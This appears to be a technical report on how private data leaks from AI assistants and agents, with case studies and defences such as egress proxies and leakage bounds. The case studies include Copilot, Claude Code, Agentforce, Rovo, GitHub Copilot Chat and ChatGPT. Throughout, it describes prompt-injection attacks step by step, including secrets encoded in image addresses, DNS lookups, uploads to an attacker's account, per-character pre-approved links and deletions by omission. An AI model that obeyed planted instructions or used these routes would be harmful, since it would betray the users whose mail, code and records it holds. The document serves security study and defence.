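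As in EchoLeak, the content security policy failed to block the flow because a permitted service fetched the outsider's address from its own servers. Here the service was the image search of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025, and the repair of EchoLeak did not remove it.

Taler recommends sanitizing output when it is displayed and treating every permitted host that fetches user-supplied addresses as a route through which data could leak. The second recommendation is hard to follow because an administrator of the chat page would have to know every feature of every permitted service, including features that other teams add later.

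Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, the company's own record of the SearchLeak flaw, labels it "Critical" on Microsoft's scale and scores it 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft gave it 6.5, a medium rating, because the victim had to click. Expert Insights also gives a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* found 6.5 there. EchoLeak, which needed no click, had scored 9.3.

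Microsoft assigned the flaw its number on 4 June 2026 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Varonis had earlier found a similar one-click attack, Reprompt, on the personal version of Copilot. According to The Next Web, Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Taler writes that the team was surprised that the technique worked against the business version, which was supposed to have extra guardrails.

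### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three new zero-click attack chains against Copilot, found by the same team that discovered EchoLeak. The team was part of Aim and became Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim. All three chains began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and Microsoft's defences against planted instructions stopped none of them. Each chain got the data out in a different way (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

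| Flaw | What Copilot produced | What contacted the outsider's server | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | A reply with an image | Bing, after the browser loaded the image | 15 November |
| CVE-2026-124132 | A saved document with a link in it | Microsoft's background processing of files | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Program code | The code itself, from inside its sandbox | 17 September |

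The image route resembled SearchLeak but did not require a click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by the middle of June, but a relay through Bing was still available a few weeks later, when Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August.

In the document route, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private text in its address, and saved it to the organisation's own storage, where it had permission to write. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and contacted the address. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A content security policy could not have stopped this, because no browser was involved. Even a user watching the chat closely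 would have seen no suspicious image.

The code route did not depend on displaying a reply. Copilot can write and run Python programs in a sandbox, and Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave it. The researchers got around this restriction, and their code sent the data straight to an outside server. Blocking all network traffic was the right kind of check, since a sandbox with no connection doesn't need a list of permitted hosts, but the isolation was faulty. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

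A later review raised the code flaw's CVSS score from 7.4 to 8.6. Microsoft labelled it Critical, although 8.6 falls in the CVSS band for "high". The other two flaws had no public scores when Cato published its findings on 3 December. Microsoft fixed the code flaw first, which fits its higher rating. That fix took four to seven weeks from Cato's report, depending on when in the reporting period Microsoft received it, and each of the others took roughly 12 to 16 weeks.

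Antipov writes that Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. The work on EchoLeak had involved going through permitted domains by hand, which Ravia called a "nitpicky process". If agents can do much of that work, this weakens any defence that relies on nobody finding the one forwarding feature among dozens of services.

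### Why the repairs did not last

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year between its two reports. The cases support a more specific criticism, which is that Microsoft checked the form of Copilot's output (the notation of a link, the markup in a finished reply, the name of a host), and an outsider could change the form and still get the data out. Microsoft could fix each gap once it knew about it, but the next attack used another notation, acted before the reply was finished or went through a different service.

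In every case, text from a private source ended up in a request to a server that was not authorized to receive it. To check for this, a filter would need to determine whether the words in an address came from the user's mailbox, even after the model had shortened or recoded them, and who would finally receive the request. Microsoft's filters used neither fact, and a list of host names identifies only the first recipient.

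The relays also make such leaks hard to notice. In all three image attacks and in the document attack, a Microsoft server delivered the data to the outsider, so a customer's network logs would show, at most, traffic between its employees and Microsoft. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), which considers how a forensic investigator would reconstruct the image attack, suggests comparing incoming emails, Copilot's replies, its searches and the browser's requests to outside domains. An investigator who checked only the domain names in those requests would find nothing unusual, because the browser contacted Bing. The evidence would be in the full address of the Bing request.

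Nobody has reported a real theft by any of these routes. The evidence that none occurred is stronger for EchoLeak and SearchLeak than for ReLeak. Microsoft, which runs the servers that forwarded the data and is well placed to check, confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and its record for SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No". For ReLeak, Cato said only that it knew of no affected customers.

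A chat window could show replies as plain text, with no images or active links. This would have stopped the image attacks in all three cases, regardless of what the model wrote or which hosts forwarded the data. It would not have stopped ReLeak's document and code routes, which sent data out through features that Copilot was meant to use. Users would also lose pictures and clickable sources, which account for much of a search assistant's convenience.

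## Permitted tools and hosts that carry data out

Limiting a chat window to plain text does not block the requests an agent makes itself. Most agents can search the web, open pages or run commands, and vendors often allow some of these actions without asking the user because the actions only read data. Looking up a forecast, for example, seems harmless because it changes nothing on the weather site.

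An agent has to send data to read anything over a network. To open a page, its software sends the page's address to the server that holds it. A search tool sends a query to a search company, and even finding out where a server is means sending its name to another server. The model fills in these values, which programmers call the arguments of the tool call, and it can put private text in any of them. The Bell–LaPadula rules treat a read as a one-way flow from the file to the reader. A web request carries data both ways, so the *-property would have to count it as a write to whoever answers it.

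Who receives the data depends on the tool. A search query goes to the search company, which might learn from it that a firm plans to buy a rival. An outsider who planted instructions in a web page usually cannot read the query, but they can set up their own site and read the address of any page the agent requests from it.

### Name lookups

Computers reach one another by numeric address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into those numbers. A program normally sends the name to a nearby server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer stored, it queries other servers, ending with a name server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner of example.com can therefore record any new name that somebody looks up under it. If a program looks up "blue.example.com", the word "blue" reaches the owner, even if no such machine exists and the program never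 connects to anything. A full name can have about 250 characters, which is enough for a password or an access key.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked data this way in 2025. It could read any file in the developer's project without asking, and it asked before running any command that wasn't on a built-in list of harmless ones. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how the blog's author, security researcher Johann Rehberger, found the list in the program's source and asked Claude Code itself to look for weaknesses in it. The agent picked out four network diagnostic commands that look up host names, including `ping`, which tests whether another machine responds.

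Rehberger planted instructions in a source file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it read a secret key from the project's settings and ran `ping` on a host name that contained the key. The DNS lookup for that name sent the key to Rehberger's server. The model had refused some earlier attempts, including ones that used domains well known from security testing, but it accepted an ordinary domain that served the same purpose.

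The list approved commands by name, but the secret was in the argument. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes the case as a failure of least privilege as well as of information flow, because the agent could run these commands with any argument at any time. Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the four commands from the list so that the user would have to approve them. Anthropic fixed it on 6 June in version 1.0.4 and later forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update. INCIBE's public record, *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates it 7.1 out of 10.

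Salesforce, which sells customer relationship software, restricted destinations instead of commands. The Trusted URLs control in its agent platform, Agentforce, is supposed to block links and images from unapproved domains. The company had already tightened its rules on destinations once. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, a security firm reported a leak in July 2025, and by 8 September Salesforce had stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

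A year later the research group Zenity Labs got data past Trusted URLs using a set of flaws it named SalesBleed. An outsider entered instructions in a public enquiry form, and Salesforce stored the entry as an ordinary sales lead. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent followed the instructions and looked up other customer records that it had permission to read. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM") that the filter mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. The agent could therefore return an image whose address contained company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Agentforce might tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the request for the image had already gone out.

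Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, calls the route DNS-based, while Antipov describes a web request to the outsider's server. Both may be right, because a browser must look up an image's host before requesting the image. Any private text in the host name leaves with the lookup, even if the later request is blocked. Zenity also found a route through the messaging service Slack, which contacted the outsider's address to build a link preview.

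Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) says that researchers confirmed the filter fix on 19 August (Poireault gives the 18th) and the last of the other fixes on 21 September. That last fix requires the user to confirm before an agent posts in Slack, where Zenity had made Agentforce send phishing messages to colleagues. Public documents record no real attack. The filter fix closes the gap that Zenity found, but such a filter must interpret every address exactly as the browser and Slack will, and any remaining difference leaves another gap.

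### A search setting that left the fetch tool on

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across its products Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal documents. An administrator can turn off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation, and might reasonably expect this to keep Rovo off the public web.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026) found that a Rovo setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens search results. In the security firm's test, a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to the end of an outsider's web address, and opened that address. The outsider could then read the tickets and documents in the server's log. Rovo did not ask for approval, and a user who reopened the chat would see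 only the suggested ticket updates.

PromptArmor blames the fetch tool, which would open any address, even one that Rovo had just composed. Checking each address first would have stopped this request, but such checks have leaks of their own. The web-search setting controlled only one feature, but any tool that could send a request to an arbitrary server could have leaked the data. An administrator who wants to remove that ability has to know every tool that has it. Rovo also displays images from outside addresses, which could be another route, though PromptArmor did not demonstrate a complete attack through it.

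PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and published after more than two months without a substantive answer. The Hacker News (2026) found no confirmed fix as of 8 August. It also pointed out that only PromptArmor had reported that turning off web search did not help. It called "zero-click" a loose description, since the user had to upload the file and make a request.

Atlassian did fix a related flaw, RovoBlast, on 8 July. An outsider put instructions in a link, and one click made Rovo send a private key from Confluence to the outsider's server. Neither company's report shows whether this fix affected the uploaded-file route. Administrators can turn Rovo off for individual apps, but on a site with several Jira apps, shared search and chat stay on as long as any of those apps uses Rovo.

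### A permitted host and somebody else's account

A list of permitted hosts would have stopped Rovo's request if it had been enforced on the fetch tool. But Rehberger had already shown in October 2025 that data can also leave through a host on the list.

Claude's Code Interpreter, a sandbox in which the model runs programs, had recently gained network access. The default setting, "Package managers only", let it download software from approved sites. According to Willison, the list on Anthropic's help page included GitHub, the main sources of JavaScript and Python packages, and two of Anthropic's own hosts, one of which was api.anthropic.com, through which customers' programs use Claude.

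The host api.anthropic.com also accepts file uploads. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a user asks Claude to summarise a document with instructions hidden in it. Claude retrieves the user's last conversation, saves it as a file in the sandbox and uploads it there. The upload uses an access key that came with the instructions, so the file goes to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can open it. Each file can be up to 30 megabytes, which would take hundreds of thousands of DNS lookups to send.

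Every connection in this attack went to an approved machine. A host list doesn't specify whose account on that machine may receive the data, so data sent to a service with millions of customers could go to any of them. In Denning's terms, "api.anthropic.com" is too coarse to be a destination, because the user's account and the outsider's account need different labels.

Rehberger reported the finding on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme, but said on 30 October that such flaws were in scope and that it had closed the report because of a process error. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that instructions could trick Claude into sending data out, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. Rehberger instead wanted the sandbox to restrict Claude to communicating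 with the logged-in user's account.

Data could leave by the same route in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files from inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one). In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, and a planted file made Claude upload documents to an outsider's account. Willison (2026) drew attention to the case on 14 January. Anthropic later changed Cowork to enforce a limit much like the one Rehberger had proposed. InfoQ (2026) describes this change only for Cowork, so Anthropic may not have made it to the Code Interpreter.

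### What an egress proxy can check

In a May 2026 account of its safeguards, Anthropic argues for hard limits on what an agent can reach, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss an attack. For network traffic, the usual hard limit is an egress proxy, a server that every outgoing web request from the sandbox must pass through. A firewall drops anything sent by another path. A program sends the proxy the name of a host, and the proxy either opens the connection or returns an error.

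Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and its destination, so a basic proxy can check the host name but not the page address, the account or the contents. To check those, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic: it presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real host. The table compares the main controls against the three kinds of leak, assuming the outsider's own server is not on any list.

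| Control | What it can check | Lookup of an outsider's domain | Page request to an outsider's server | Upload to an outsider's account on a permitted host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall with a list of addresses | Numeric address | Passes through the permitted resolver | Stopped | Passes |
| Resolver with a list of names | Host name | Stopped | Stopped, unless the request uses a numeric address | Passes |
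| Proxy without decryption | Host name | Passes if the sandbox has its own resolver | Stopped | Passes |
| Proxy with decryption and an account check | Whole request | Passes if the sandbox has its own resolver | Stopped | Stopped |

Pluto Security found that, as of April 2026, Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting customers' agents, used a decrypting proxy. Programs in the sandbox identified themselves to the proxy with a token that any process there could read, and the token contained the full list of permitted hosts. Code that an agent wrote on an attacker's instructions could therefore learn which hosts to try, so the list has to be safe even if an attacker knows it.

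A strict list of permitted hosts makes an agent less useful, because the agent cannot open a documentation site or download a package from a host that nobody thought to include. If a proxy decrypts the traffic, programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working. The proxy also handles all the traffic in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

A proxy also checks only the requests that pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts egress proxies as part of the reference monitor, provided that the enforcement points together check every security-relevant action and nothing can bypass them. Cowork does not meet this condition because its web search and web fetch tools bypass the network rules, as the Cloud Security Alliance warns and Anthropic's documentation discloses. Cowork's browser also runs outside the virtual machine, with the user's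 cookies and logged-in sessions. A company could therefore restrict the sandbox to three hosts, and the agent could still request a page from any server. The Alliance recommends turning web search off unless the work needs it.

### Controlling name lookups

A sandbox that sends all its web traffic through a proxy does not need to look up host names itself. The program gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks it up only after finding it on the list of permitted hosts, so unlisted names never reach an outside name server. If some programs have to look up names directly, the operator can provide a resolver that answers for listed domains and rejects all other queries without forwarding them.

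Either arrangement would have stopped the Claude Code leak. Both make ordinary diagnostic commands fail for unlisted hosts, and programs that cannot use a proxy may stop working. An operator can instead allow all lookups and monitor them for suspicious patterns, such as very long names or a burst of new names under one domain. This keeps the whole web reachable but can miss a short password, which fits into a single ordinary-looking name.

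Lists of permitted domain names often contain wildcards, which allow every name under a domain. Some domain owners let customers run name servers for their own part of the domain, and those servers receive the lookups for names in that part. A wildcard for a large hosting company could therefore allow lookups that carry data to an outsider who rents space there.

### Tying requests to the user's account

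In the repaired version of Cowork, the virtual machine receives a token for the current session. A proxy inside the machine passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that token, so an upload with an outsider's key fails even though the host is permitted. According to InfoQ, the proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch another address. Without that rule, a permitted host could act as a relay, as Bing did in the attacks on Copilot. Because the proxy runs on the same machine as the code it restricts, the protection works only if that code cannot stop or replace the proxy. This is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

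Anthropic could build this check because it runs the service and knows how its tokens work. A company that wanted the same protection for every host on its list would need a separate rule for each service. Forkast, summarising Anthropic's account, reports that every function of every listed host is open to attack. Rehberger suspected that other hosts on the package-manager list would allow similar leaks. Such a rule can also interfere with legitimate work, for example when a contractor has to upload files to a client's account.

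Even a perfect account check lets an agent publish data through the user's own account. The GitHub comment appeared under Alex's name, and most of the leaked screenshots were in developers' own accounts. Stopping those leaks requires checking the data in the request, for example by comparing the data's label with who can see the page.

### Sandboxes with no network

Removing the network connection closes all three routes in the table. This suits tasks for which the user can supply everything in advance, such as analysing a spreadsheet. But without a connection, an agent can't install a missing package, consult current documentation or test code against an online service. Many coding tasks need at least one of these, which is why Anthropic's default setting permitted package downloads.

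The isolation also has to be complete. Amazon Web Services offers a sandbox mode in AgentCore that is supposed to block agents' code from accessing outside networks. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, found that code in the sandbox could still send data out through domain name lookups, and that an outsider could send data back in the answers. ReLeak's code route also relied on a sandbox with faulty isolation.

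Operators can reduce the damage from such faults by keeping secrets out of the sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it. A component outside the sandbox can add the access key to an approved request after it leaves, so neither the model nor the code it writes handles the key. This works because the model does not need to read the key. It does not work for a contract that the user wants summarised, because the contract has to be in the agent's context and the summary has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

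## Data carried by choice, order and omission

Private data left Copilot, Claude and Rovo inside image addresses, host names and uploads. An operator could prevent this by limiting an agent to requests written in advance, such as visits to a fixed set of pages. But the agent would still choose which page to open, and a private record could influence that choice. This is the implicit flow that Denning described, in which no message has to contain the data.

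### How much a choice can carry

If an outsider can tell k actions apart, such as visits to the k pages of a website, one free choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits. A series of n such choices has kⁿ possible outcomes and can carry up to n × log₂ k bits. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) gives the matching limit for programs, which can leak at most the logarithm of the number of outcomes an observer can distinguish.

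A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits. An agent can signal it with twenty two-way choices, which have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible outcomes, or with six ten-way choices, one per digit. If the agent chooses among 64 actions each time, it needs four choices, because three give only 262,144 outcomes.

| Secret | Bits | Choices among 2 | Among 10 | Among 64 | Among 1,000 |
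|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A salary in one of 256 bands | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A six-digit code | 19.9 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 256 | 78 | 43 | 26 |

Doing nothing counts as one of the k actions if the outsider would notice it. An agent that goes through a list of 20 routine items can signal 20 bits through its choice of which to skip. Order can also carry data. An agent that has to open ten particular pages once each can do so in 3,628,800 orders, more than enough to convey a six-digit code. The agent would have done exactly what its user asked, and the set of pages it opened would be the same on every run.

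These figures are upper limits, because an attack reaches them only if the planted instructions convey the code to the model, the model applies it without mistakes, and the outsider sees every action. An accidental leak has no agreed code, but an observer such as the health site's operator in the earlier example may not need one.

### Min-entropy leakage

Counting bits this way treats all values of the secret as equally likely, which real secrets often are not. People choose birthdays as codes, and most medical tests come back negative. Smith (2009) proposed measuring a leak by how much it helps an attacker who has one guess. As *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) explains, Smith called the attacker's chance of success the secret's vulnerability, V. Before the agent acts, the best guess is the most probable value:

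V(S) = maxₛ p(s).

After seeing an action o, the attacker picks whichever value is now most probable. Averaged over all the actions the agent might take, the chance of success is

V(S | O) = Σₒ maxₛ p(s) p(o | s),

where p(o | s) is the probability that the agent takes action o when the secret is s. The min-entropy of a secret is −log₂ V, and the min-entropy leakage is the amount by which it falls:

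leakage = log₂ ( V(S | O) / V(S) ).

Suppose an agent reads an email with a random six-digit code and then opens one of ten help pages according to the first digit. An observer who knows this rule has a one in 1,000,000 chance of guessing the code before the visit, and a one in 100,000 chance after seeing which page the agent opened. The visit leaks log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The limit of log₂ k follows from the definition. No probability p(o | s) is greater than 1, so no term in the sum is greater than V(S). With k possible actions there are k terms, so V(S | O) is at most k times V(S). This holds for any probability distribution over the secrets and any randomness in the model's choices. The limit is useful for agents because an operator can often count the actions available to a language model, even though nobody can write down the probabilities behind its next action.

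Earlier work mostly measured leaks by Shannon entropy, the average amount of information in an outcome, which can rank programs differently from min-entropy leakage. For example, one program prints all of a 64-bit secret in one case out of eight and otherwise prints a constant, while another always prints the secret's last nine bits. By Shannon entropy, the second program leaks more, 9 bits against about 8.2. By min-entropy, the first leaks more, about 61 bits against 9, because an attacker who sees its output can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight, whereas the second program leaves 55 bits unknown. An agent that usually behaves well but occasionally publishes an entire password resembles the first program.

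Smith's measure is an average, so it can understate the harm to an individual. If one patient in a hundred tests positive, an attacker who always guesses "negative" is right 99 per cent of the time. A page visit that reveals the result raises this to 100 per cent. The measured leakage is only about 0.015 bits, although the patient who tested positive has lost all secrecy. Alvim (2018) also objects that the measure assumes an attacker who must guess the secret exactly, when many attackers would be satisfied with part of it. A theorem restated in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) largely answers this objection. However much an attacker gains from a full or partial guess, the greatest possible leakage measured by that gain is no larger than the greatest possible min-entropy leakage, so the limit of log₂ k also covers partial guesses.

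### CamoLeak

In June 2025, a researcher at the security company Legit Security used fixed image addresses to get private code out of GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant on GitHub's website that works with the access rights of the person asking. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes instructions in an invisible comment on a pull request, which reached Copilot when any user asked about that pull request.

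Putting private text in an image address did not work, because GitHub's content security policy allows images only from GitHub's own hosts. Users can still show outside images in their documents because GitHub replaces each outside address with a cryptographically signed address on its image proxy, Camo. Camo fetches an image only if the signature is valid. Copilot could not produce signatures, so it could not create a new address that would work.

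The researcher instead had GitHub sign one address for each letter and symbol in advance, and included them all in the hidden instructions. Copilot then spelled out private text as a row of images. The browser requested the images in order, and Camo fetched each one from the researcher's server, which logged the text one character at a time. Every image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing. The researcher used this to obtain the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. Copilot also searched a victim's code for a cloud access key and sent out what it found.

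The signatures worked as GitHub designed them to, since Copilot used only addresses that GitHub had approved. The private data was encoded in which addresses Copilot picked and in what order, not in the addresses themselves. Signing each address does not restrict that choice or order. With 64 signed addresses, each image could carry up to six bits, so a 40-character key would take 40 images.

Legit Security rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed it by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, and the flaw became public on 8 October, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

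### ZombieAgent

The same idea worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Earlier attacks had told ChatGPT to add private data to the end of an outsider's web address, so OpenAI had recently restricted it to opening addresses exactly as it received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how a researcher at that security company got around the rule with an email that listed a ready-made address for each letter, each digit and a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, it read the email, found the private data and opened the matching addresses one after another to spell it out. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, before the user saw any reply.

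A choice among 37 addresses carries about 5.2 bits. The requests might arrive out of order, so Radware also prepared addresses that stood for a character in a particular position, such as "a in fourth place". Covering the letters and digits in blocks of ten characters takes 360 addresses. The longer list makes the attack more reliable but does not increase the amount of data per character.

Radware reported the ZombieAgent flaw in ChatGPT on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. SecurityBrief US's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026) reported the disclosure on 8 January.

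Anthropic's Claude had a related gap. Its web-fetching tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used links on fetched pages to extract data. Paul's website told Claude that it had to find the user's profile by following a link for each letter. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to Paul.

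In this version every page has a new address, and the last address Claude opens can encode the whole word. The attack therefore never needs Claude to open the same address twice, and it doesn't depend on the order in which requests arrive. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched, which also prevents Claude from using the tool to click through a legitimate site. An outsider with several pages in the search results can presumably still see which of them Claude opens.

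### Only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a more general check. A separate crawler scans the public web, as a search engine does, without access to anybody's conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If it is there, the agent may open it. If not, the software either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

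OpenAI reasons that an address that already existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. It considered using a list of trusted sites but found this insufficient, because many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the check also applies to page visits in the Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. If a site has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, OpenAI asks the user to confirm every link to that site.

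The check stops an agent from composing an address around a secret, but the secret can still determine which known address the agent opens. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an ordinary blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, enough for one per letter and digit, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this route. Somebody with a larger site could assign a three-digit number to each of 1,000 pages, so that two visits would reveal a six-digit code. The user would see no warning, because both addresses are public.

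Rehberger, who writes the blog, suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would disrupt a simple code in which one page always stands for one letter. Banning repeat visits reduces capacity only slightly at first. Five visits among 36 pages have about 60 million possible outcomes with repeats and about 45 million without, a difference of less than half a bit. The ban matters more over a long session because the pages run out. Without repeats, a choice among all possible sequences of visits to 36 pages, of any length, can carry about 140 bits. That is too few for a 256-bit key, although an outsider can publish more pages.

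Rehberger also doubts that every team at OpenAI will know about the check and use it. An earlier version of the address checks, which OpenAI added in December 2023, was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

### The records an agent does not delete

An agent can also disclose private data through the text it leaves unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which the outsider supplies all the text. In the paper's running example, Jane's agent holds information about Mark's mental health that his former wife, Emily, has no right to. Emily creates a shared page of true and false statements about Mark's diagnosis, describes the page as a database that needs cleaning, and asks the agent to delete the entries that don't match its records. The agent deletes the false statements, and Emily learns which ones are true by reading those that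 remain.

Emily can do this without planting instructions. She sends the agent an ordinary request, and the agent adds no words to the page. She needs to know enough about Mark to include the truth among her guesses, but she can also choose statements that narrow down something she doesn't know. With twenty well-chosen statements about a six-digit code, each true of half the possible codes, she could identify the code from which statements the agent deleted.

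Shim and colleagues ran the attack three times in each of 105 simulated scenarios, against five defences that rely on a language model's judgement. They measured the share of sensitive items that leaked and compared it with the results of two earlier attacks, which used urgency, false authority or forged consent.

| Defence | Items leaked under the stronger earlier attack | Items leaked under the omission attack |
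|---|---|---|
| Prompt requiring the data subject's consent | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| Prompt setting out consent and identity checks as fixed steps | 3.0% | 75.6% |
| Stricter version of the same steps | 1.7% | 69.7% |
| Prompt to consider privacy norms before acting | 32.5% | 67.7% |
| Second model screening what the agent sends | 19.2% | 54.2% |

The elaborate consent procedures did best against the earlier attacks and worst against this one. Each starts when the agent receives a request for information, but the agent did not treat a clean-up job as one, so it never started the procedure. The rate fell to 2.3 per cent with FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence, which checks each outgoing action in software outside the agent's conversation.

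The agents in this test ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, chosen partly because it was cheap, and another language model judged whether an item had leaked. Stronger models may detect the attack more often. Shim and colleagues also tried the attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where 34.7 per cent of items leaked even with a different privacy checker in place. That figure is weaker evidence for leaks by omission because it counts only facts that the agent wrote word for word on the shared page. In the run the paper describes, the agent added a list of "verified entries" containing the diagnoses, which a filter could have caught by comparing outgoing text with the private records.

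### Clicks and navigation

Shopping agents reveal facts about their users through clicks, without any outsider asking for them. *SPILLage*, a study of oversharing, distinguishes what an agent types from what it does on a site. An agent shopping for glucose test strips might type "for recently divorced women" into the search box, or type only the product name and then click a filter for divorce party supplies. The site's operator can log either action, and each discloses a divorce that is irrelevant to the purchase.

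The researchers gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live sites of Amazon and eBay, each with a made-up user's background in the form of a chat history, an email or a plain description. They ran every task with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in all, and counted each action that revealed an irrelevant fact. The results for GPT-4o were as follows, counting only actions that referred to the fact directly:

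| Framework and site | Revealed by typing | Revealed by clicking or navigating |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use, Amazon | 182 | 905 |
| Browser-Use, eBay | 58 | 28 |
| AutoGen, Amazon | 4 | 223 |
| AutoGen, eBay | 46 | 342 |

The study's headline finding, that agents reveal five times as much by what they do as by what they type, comes from the first row. In the second row, typing revealed more, so the ratio depends on the framework and the site. The counts also include trivial facts, such as a preference for Bluetooth, alongside intimate ones. In a separate count of facts that an observer could only infer, Browser-Use with GPT-4o on Amazon revealed more by typing (325 cases) than by navigating (45), perhaps because a single click is harder to interpret than a phrase. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

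In a small trial with 13 made-up users, instructing the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9 to 86.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have drawn the model's attention to the facts it was supposed to ignore.

### Why content filters miss these leaks

A content filter checks what an agent sends for private data. In CamoLeak and ZombieAgent, each request contained an address that the outsider had written before the agent read anything private. In the omission attack, the words left on the page were Emily's. A click on a product filter on a shop's site sends the shop a label that the shop wrote. Comparing any of these items with the user's records one at a time shows little or nothing, and blocking every page address that ends in "a" would be useless.

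Since the log of one run cannot show whether a secret determined the agent's choice, a filter can only look for suspicious patterns, such as requests for 40 tiny images from one server. This may catch someone spelling out a long key, but two visits to a site with 1,000 pages can also carry data, and they look like ordinary browsing. Shim and colleagues expect that attackers could also split one fact across several messages that would each pass a check.

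### What limits on choice achieve

An operator who can't detect these leaks can still limit their size. Lampson suggested this compromise in 1973 for channels that are impractical to close. An agent that may make at most n visible choices among k actions leaks at most n × log₂ k bits. If an agent may open one page out of 1,000 after reading private data, an attacker's chance of guessing a six-digit code rises from one in a million to at most one in a thousand. The same visit leaves about 246 bits of a 256-bit key unknown, so the key is safe. But it can fully reveal a yes-or-no diagnosis, which the operator can prevent only by allowing no visible choices after the agent reads the private data.

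The limit has to cover the total leakage of each secret across all sessions, not just the leakage in each session. If each session leaks four bits, an outsider who can get the agent to run five times obtains the six-digit code. A one-time code that expires after a few minutes is safer from this attack than a diagnosis, which stays true for years.

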